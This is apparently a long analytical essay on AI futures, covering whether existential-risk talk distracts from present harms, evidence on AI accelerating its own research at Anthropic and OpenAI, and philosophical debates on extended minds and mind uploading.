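These problems would be no less serious if a singularity were possible. Concern about a singularity competes with them only if attention to one leaves less for the other. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial argued that it does, and urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. Thorstad has made a similar argument, separate from his doubts about growth.

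The argument has two premises, according to Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not yet exist. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

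Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment did rise sharply, but the success of ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives can also dominate policy debates without talk of extinction, as those in the tobacco and energy industries did while playing down the risks of their products. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Even if all four effects were real, people can often attend to more than one problem. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction, but think critics have exaggerated it.

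In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from some of the same events. They point out that an organisation that campaigns on extinction risk helped with the vetoed bill, and that the president of the European Commission repeated that organisation's warning to the European Parliament in 2023. They also reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. Many defined the dangerous kind of AI by inner states such as self-awareness, and few discussed who owns the computers or how institutions would respond. The review is good evidence of gaps in that literature, although it left out books and forum posts, where much of the debate takes place.

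Neither group shows what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A speech shows that a warning reached a politician, but it does not show that she neglected something else because of it, and a few Californian laws do not show that attention is unlimited. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals largely with present uses such as hiring and lending, but it is weak evidence for either side because officials proposed it in 2021, before the warnings became prominent.

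The effect on the public is easier to measure. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

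The table gives the main effects of reading about existential threats. The adjusted p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if there were no true effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
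| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would be serious (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would be serious (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the last six numbers should be negative. Only one is, and that negative result did not recur in the larger third study. The uncorrected figures for that study make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group of that study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

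This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about present harms. It does not show what years of such coverage would do, and it cannot show how governments or charities divide their resources. Survey respondents can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a foundation has limited money and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Testing the claim for such institutions would require records of grants and legislation from before and after the warnings spread, and an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

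*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the public is easily distracted. The paper tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Talk of extinction may influence officials and wealthy donors more than voters, but the surveys provide the least information about those two groups.

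### Near-term and long-term ethics

Hoes and Gilardi do not think people have to choose a side, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Some philosophers go further and reject the division. In 2020 Carina Prunkl (one of Swoboda's co-authors) and Jess Whittlestone argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several differences: whether the AI exists yet, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, a government could use today's face recognition to make itself almost impossible to remove, with effects that might last for generations.

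Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A *decisive* risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and concentrated power, until a society is too weak to survive a shock that it could once have withstood. If accumulative risks are real, work on present harms also addresses existential risk, whether or not an intelligence explosion occurs.

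Current and future AI systems also share technical problems. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program did what its designers had specified rather than what they wanted, a small, real case of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. Researchers who learn to prevent such failures may help both today's patients and anyone who later has to control a more powerful system.

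The overlap between reducing present harms and preventing extinction has limits. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed and carelessness, so correcting those failings would make research on superintelligence unnecessary. They reply that people may need to study the extreme cases to learn which failings matter most. They also give an example of the two goals conflicting, in which cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data could help people now but do little to prevent extinction. A regulator with ten inspectors may therefore have to choose between checking hiring software for discrimination and checking the largest models for dangerous abilities.

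## Is AI now speeding up its own improvement?

Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development affects how soon much more capable models will arrive, and so partly determines how a regulator should divide its inspectors. Several company leaders said in 2026 that it had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a September essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the main driver of recent advances. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that Google's chief executive told investors two weeks later to expect further acceleration. The blog is weak evidence of what either man said, and executives have commercial reasons to make such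 claims.

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because it has two senses. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026 notes that it often means full automation, in which AI develops its successors without any human intervention. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved this. In the broader sense used here, AI systems are clearly helping to improve AI systems, but that alone proves little, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion. Progress will keep accelerating only if the feedback is strong enough, and economists have a way to measure its strength.

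### The returns parameter

Their measure is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Efficiency doubles when software needs half the computing power to reach the same performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model, fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

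Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and take a year to double the total amount of research done. If r is 1.2, software becomes about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 10.4 months, 13 percent less time than the first. If r is 0.7, software becomes only about 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 14.8 months, 23 percent longer than the first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

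| r | First three doublings of research | Time for a thousandfold gain in software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months | about 5.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12, 12 and 12 months | about 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months | about 80 years |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ord's version of the economists' equation has the same threshold, with r equal to λ divided by β. With r at 1.2, growth is not very dramatic in the first few years, so an r slightly above 1 does not mean an overnight explosion. The starting speed matters just as much, because every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long if the first doubling took one month instead of twelve.

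The calculation makes several assumptions that favour an explosion. It assumes that AI has already taken over the research completely, that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, that better software comes into use at once, and that r stays the same however good the software gets. It also leaves out experiments, which use chips that could otherwise run AI researchers. The assumption that the supply of chips is fixed works against an explosion, since companies will probably keep buying more.

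### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how quickly past research had improved AI algorithms and concluded that once AI automated the research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. In a sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Outcomes across that range run from progress that soon slows to a crawl to an intelligence explosion.

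Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much research would speed up at the moment of full automation, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. From these estimates, they guessed that an explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into one. Such an explosion would be much smaller than the one Good described, though three years of progress in one would still be alarming.

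These numbers are less certain than their precision suggests. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they had more chips to try them on, the same effort with a fixed number of chips would achieve less, and the true r would be lower.

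### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips might learn very little. How much a chip shortage matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. If σ is zero, research labour and chips are needed in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

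Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips. In their second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was close to zero. Their data on research computing and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

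The disagreement depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest models. If they do, AI researchers can do most of their work on small experiments, and more efficient software will let them run more of these on the same chips. If ideas often work on a small scale but fail on a large one, someone has to run the large experiment, and adding researchers doesn't make the result arrive sooner. Eth and Davidson recognised this problem, as well as the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, but thought researchers could probably find ways around both.

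*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines another possible bottleneck, the tasks that only people can do. In its model, better technology lets each chip do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that need people. An explosion is therefore easier to start if new systems can do new kinds of work than if they only do the old kinds more efficiently. But the model deliberately leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it cannot show which of Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results is right.

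### How strong the feedback is at present

An estimate of r applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is while people still do much of it. They distinguish two loops. In one, existing algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, whether people or AI do the research. In the other, which they call the *core feedback loop*, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms.

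They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Elasticities along a loop multiply, and the totals for separate loops add. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.4 percent. It also makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability raises the rate of improvement by another 0.8 percent. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.8. Because this is below 1, growth would slow down without more staff or chips. If AI became more useful, so that each 1 percent of capability raised the rate of improvement by 1.4 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate by itself.

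To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the score made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, became available. They conclude that this feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

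The 9 percent is a rough estimate based on how much engineers say the tools help them, so it would be too high if they exaggerate. Even if the true figure were above 15 percent, the explosion might be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising AI but much more slowly at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that acceleration can start and then stop, because elasticities change when some input runs short.

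The pace of progress alone does not show whether the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. A disease can be spreading from person to person while there are still few cases, and a contaminated well can make a whole town ill without any such spread. Similarly, AI development could become self-amplifying before anyone notices a speed-up, or could speed up greatly for other reasons, such as more funding.

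### The speed-up at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to rate the work. But the company had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace. Both findings can be true because AI can take over many tasks without removing what delays the others.

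METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

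The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had recently given lower figures in documents published with new models, at least 1.5 times for one model in September and 1.7 times for another. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. If models now arrive that close together, months of training may be less of an obstacle than they seemed in 2025.

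*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make any later pace look fast. The public cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would help other companies go faster. METR takes no payment for its work, but the public still has to trust its judgement about data that Anthropic chose to share.

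METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it called the figure tentative and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power used to train models, was not responsible. But companies also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI credit for the effect of those chips. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

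software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays fixed, labour must grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If compute grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough, and the extra chips account for 45 percent of the gain. Faster researchers can use more chips, so Anthropic had good reason to buy them. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below one half.

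If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, it still seems reasonable to credit AI with what happened in 2026. It is much less reasonable to predict an explosion on that basis, because r measures how much software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. If each round of improvement requires buying more computing power, the loop can only go as fast as factories and power stations allow.

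In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the newest model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. Even if the estimate were right, the formula implies that twelve times the labour would make progress only about four times as fast if research compute stayed fixed.

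METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. It also thought Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

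### Naam's reading of the figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November update estimated that agents working alone had succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures are also self-reported.

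The average covers tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, adds that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. One researcher thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. If AI takes over everything except choosing what to try, the speed at which people choose could limit the pace of research.

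The update reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7, far less than twelve. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up progress by about a third.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside AI companies undermine forecasts of an imminent singularity. METR's best-known chart shows the length of tasks that models can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. A leading model of early 2026 could complete tasks of about four hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that on real research work, models are that reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes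 at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data to allow for unclear or impossible tasks, though he says this makes little difference to his conclusions. A more serious problem is that staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. If they chose harder tasks, success rates would rise slowly even while the agents were getting much better.

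Naam's figure of 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46 percent on tasks of several hours are for much the same agents, and they differ mostly because Naam's requires a higher success rate. An agent must be highly reliable to work unsupervised, so Naam's figure is the better guide to full automation. But a researcher who can quickly spot and discard bad results may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could run the whole loop soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has sped up the people who run it now.

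His claim about the pace of AI as a whole is better supported. He says much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from the company catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. OpenAI's internal figures also support his view. According to iXBT, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on the Epoch index since August 2025, while Epoch's own figure for the frontier since late 2024 is 14. That would be a speed-up of about 17 percent, much less than the doubling METR found at Anthropic, though the two companies do not measure in exactly the same way.

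### Programs that rewrite themselves

So far the feedback has come mainly from AI helping people to build new models. A few researchers have tried to make a system improve itself directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one such attempt, which a team from six American universities published in November without peer review. They let a model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without further training. They reported that the best edit raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

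The newspaper found no independent replication. Most sessions ended without the model submitting an edit, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions as they would have to in an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It concludes that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

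### What this does to Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers's proportionality thesis now has better evidence than the story of Turing. At two companies, more capable systems are doing a growing share of designing their successors, and an outside group thinks they have noticeably sped up that work at one of the companies. But the thesis requires proportionate gains generation after generation, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that current gains are too small. Even an exact measurement of r would not fully test the thesis, because part of any gain in efficiency only provides more copies of the same researcher.

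Thorstad's complaint that defenders offer almost no evidence was fairer in 2024 than it is now. His specific doubts have held up better. Diminishing returns are central to every model described here, and Whitfill and Wu's second result is a more precise version of his bottleneck argument. He could also point out that one company doubling its pace for a year is a very short trend, and that even population growth, which followed its curve for centuries, eventually departed from it. A self-sustaining explosion on fixed computing power therefore remains possible but unproven, and the range for r is so wide that great confidence either way is hard to justify.

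Better data could narrow the disagreement fairly quickly. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials in which a company could, for example, give some teams more chips and others more AI help, then compare how much each achieved. Such trials would measure σ directly instead of inferring it from old accounts.

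It would also help if companies used the same measure. OpenAI has proposed *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and has published its own scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that these scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training greatly improved the models. The scores then improved sharply in 2026, but Toby Ord suspects that the shape of their curve is an artefact of measurement. Perplexity could therefore supplement tests of real work but not replace them.

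The best evidence would be how the pace of progress changes as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose Claude's share of Anthropic's work rises from a quarter to nearly all, while the company's research computing stays roughly constant. If progress levels off at about twice its old speed, new ideas are becoming harder to find too quickly for AI to compensate, much as Thorstad expected. If each doubling of software efficiency keeps taking less time than the last, r is above 1 and Good's feedback loop is running.

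## Would an extended or uploaded mind still be ours?

If Good's feedback loop runs, people will want to know whether they can share in the intelligence it produces. As Geraci and Robinson describe them, Moravec and Kurzweil think humans will be able to match superintelligent machines only by merging with them. Many transhumanists find this hopeful because they believe the merger has already begun. If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, a superhuman AI could one day be part of ours, making us superhuman too.

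This reasoning also depends on claims that could all be false even if the extended mind thesis is true of Otto. The AI would have to work as closely with a person as the notebook does with Otto, and the resulting mind would have to belong to the person rather than to the machine. If people eventually gave up their brains entirely, they would also have to survive the change.

### The pencil and the mathematician

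The best-known objection is to the extended mind thesis itself. Adams and Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and they suggest Clark would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse him of the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that something is part of a process because it interacts closely with that process. For example, the heart and the kidneys interact constantly, but the heart does not filter blood.

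Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the body, but they deny that any actual mind does (Piredda, 2017, *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*). They object that defenders of the extended mind have no "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process count as thinking. They themselves propose that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas words in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them. Human memory also has peculiarities that Otto's notebook lacks, such as recalling the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

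Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, however closely it interacts with the rest of the monkey, but it can still be part of a system that thinks. Defenders need to show only that Otto and his notebook form such a system, not that the notebook thinks by itself. Clark has also pointed out that someone who pictures a Venn diagram in her head is using symbols whose meaning depends on convention, and nobody denies that she is thinking.

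The reply answers the riddle but leaves open which of the things a person interacts with are parts of the mind. Much depends on how we describe memory. If memory is whatever stores information and makes it available to guide action, the notebook qualifies. If it must also show the effects that psychologists find in human brains, the notebook does not qualify, but neither would the memory of an intelligent alien who, unlike humans, recalled the middle of a list perfectly. This second description seems too strict, so the broader one is more plausible, but it does not imply that every useful gadget is part of somebody's mind.

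Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, who wrote about the pencil) and Maher add a further condition in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think a mind extends into a tool only if the person and the tool together take responsibility for what they represent as true. Otto could meet this condition. If he finds that the museum has moved, he crosses out the old address and regards the mistake as his own.

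### An AI assistant in place of the notebook

Clowes and Gärtner update the example in a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, a 2021 collection of essays they edited with Hipólito. They imagine a "Web-Otto" who relies on smartphone apps instead of a notebook. Suppose he also has an AI assistant that reads his email, remembers what he tells it and answers questions. The table shows how the four features of Otto's case apply to what the assistant has stored for him and to the new answers it gives.

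| Feature | Facts he asked it to remember | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| He regularly consults it when it is relevant | Yes, if he has a signal and keeps paying | The same |
| He can get at the information easily | Yes | Yes |
| He accepts the information automatically | Probably, for things like appointments | Only if he is not very careful |
| He consciously accepted it in the past | Yes, unless the assistant has changed it | No |

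The stored facts come close to Otto's notebook. The main difference is that the assistant can rewrite them. If it combines two notes into a summary, it may record something that Web-Otto never accepted. This does not disqualify the assistant, since people's own memories also change over time, but it makes frequent checking more important.

The third condition is awkward because it requires Web-Otto to trust the information, whether or not that trust is wise, so a gullible user could have a more extended mind than a careful one. This matters a great deal for superhuman AI, because people often could not check its answers and would have to either accept them without understanding them or not use them. Accepting them would meet the condition, but it would be a strange way for a person to become more intelligent.

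Some people rely on technology almost as heavily as Otto does on his notebook. In their chapter, Schneider and Corabi mention Deacon Patrick Jones, who had many concussions and cannot remember new things for more than a few seconds. Software gives him the information he needs throughout the day. His case supports the idea that technology can do some of the work of memory, but most people use their phones much less intimately. Schneider and Corabi point out that a heart-rate app takes in one measurement and shows it on a screen, whereas the parts of a brain exchange information through a vast number of connections.

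The screen would also limit how much a person could learn from a superhuman assistant. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours. A program that writes 100 words a second produces 2.88 million in the same time, so its owner could read about one word in 24, or one in 24,000 if a thousand copies were running. The program could summarise its work, but it would then decide what its owner needed to see.

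### When the tool does most of the thinking

Whether such a person has become more intelligent depends partly on the comparison. A person with an assistant may do better than the same person alone even if the person contributes nothing, so the pair should also do better than the assistant alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

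These experiments were short and used the AI of the time, and people may learn to work with AI better. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to share in superhuman intelligence, because a superhuman AI would be better than people at nearly every task. If Web-Otto's contribution makes the results worse, we can hardly credit him with the intelligence behind them.

Whether people come to depend on such tools is a separate question. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems correctly than those who practised without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam that everyone took without help. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and scored about the same on the exam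 as those who had practised without AI.

A defender of the extended mind can object that taking away the chatbot before the exam was like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. Everybody depends on their brain, so dependence on a tool does not show that the tool is outside the mind. This reply is fair if the tool is always available, but less persuasive about students, who were supposed to learn to recognise a wrong answer and explain a right one. People who lose these abilities can no longer take responsibility for the answers in the way Adams and Maher require. They are more like a minister who signs whatever her advisers write and does not become brilliant by signing a brilliant report.

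A closer connection might help. Clark gives the example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it with a silicon chip. Schneider and Corabi agree that the chip would be part of her mind, and think it could in principle work from outside her body by radio. They mention an artificial hippocampus, which helps the brain form memories and has used a processor outside the body. Diva would remain in charge, since she would still decide what to divide and why.

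Schneider and Corabi say that conscious attention and working memory can handle only about four items at a time. That is the main limit, and even very good chips might not remove it. If silicon can't support consciousness, people could add any amount of unconscious processing, but the results would still have to pass through conscious attention and working memory. People could get past the limit only by biologically improving the conscious parts of the brain, or by leaving decisions to unconscious processes. Uploading might remove the limit by replacing the brain entirely.

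### Ways to upload a mind

Chalmers describes three main methods of uploading a mind. In *destructive uploading*, technicians freeze a brain, slice it thinly, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer simulation. In *gradual uploading*, tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place one at a time. In *non-destructive uploading*, a scanner records everything needed without harming the brain. Chalmers wrote that no such scanner was in prospect.

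Chalmers also considers rebuilding people from records such as videos, writings and medical scans, which a superintelligence might do long after their deaths. He says his own strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

In another chapter of the 2021 collection, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that people will probably never be able to upload a mind. Freezing a brain destroys information about how it behaves over time, and that information can't be recovered from the brain's wiring alone. Researchers know the wiring of a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach, yet clusters with the same wiring behave differently in different animals. Even if technicians recorded 99.99 percent of a human brain's roughly 100 billion neurons correctly, they would get ten million wrong. Uploading a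 brain gradually, by replacing one neuron a second, would take more than 3,000 years.

Some of these difficulties depend on very demanding assumptions. Piccinini requires the copy to match a particular brain precisely, while Chalmers thinks it need only be accurate to within the brain's ordinary background noise. People who lose some neurons usually remain recognisably the same. The robots could also work in parallel. If a million robots each replaced one neuron an hour, they would finish in about eleven years. But nobody knows how to build the robots or which details of a neuron they would have to copy. Piccinini therefore has good reason to doubt that anyone now alive will upload, but his case that nobody ever will is much weaker.

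### Whether an upload would be conscious

A perfect imitation of a person would be of little use to that person if it felt nothing. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. *Functionalists* hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and supports it by asking what would happen to consciousness during gradual uploading.

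Suppose that robots replace the neurons in a person's brain, one at a time, with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have made a fully conscious person unconscious, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the person would at some point barely see colours but still describe them as vividly as ever and sincerely think nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would probably remain.

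He supports the conclusion by distinguishing properties that depend on a system's organisation from those that depend on its material. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on material, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because computing depends only on organisation. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious.

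The argument is strong against anyone who accepts that the circuits could work but thinks consciousness would disappear at a definite point. It is weaker against someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology and would fade gradually, because the circuits would produce the same reports whether or not anybody felt anything. What half-uploaded people say is therefore no evidence about what they feel.

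This also limits a test Schneider proposes. Doctors would put a chip into a part of the brain responsible for consciousness and see whether the patient's experience continued normally. If patients kept reporting that their vision had gone dark, and better chips did not help, silicon would probably be the wrong material for consciousness. But if the chip imitated the neurons perfectly, patients would say everything was fine whether or not their experience had changed. The test could therefore give good evidence that silicon fails, but much weaker evidence that it works.

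Piccinini accepts that a true replacement for the brain would probably be conscious, but doubts that digital circuits could provide one, because consciousness may depend on physical properties of neurons that such circuits do not copy. He also distinguishes replacing a brain from simulating one. A computer that calculates what a brain will do next only describes the brain's activity, as a weather forecast describes rain. This leaves an important gap in the case for destructive uploading, because Chalmers's thought experiment supports consciousness in circuits that do what neurons do. Extending that conclusion to a program running on an ordinary computer requires a further argument.

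### Whether the upload would be the same person

Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers points out that an identical twin could match him molecule for molecule and still not be him, since killing the twin would leave him alive. Similarly, an upload could have all of a person's memories and character without being that person.

The clearest problem arises when the original person survives the upload. Suppose a scanner copies Dave into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and think of his house and friends as their own. But BioDave goes home after the scan while DigiDave wakes up in a computer, so they are already having different experiences and can't be one person. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and has the better claim to the house.

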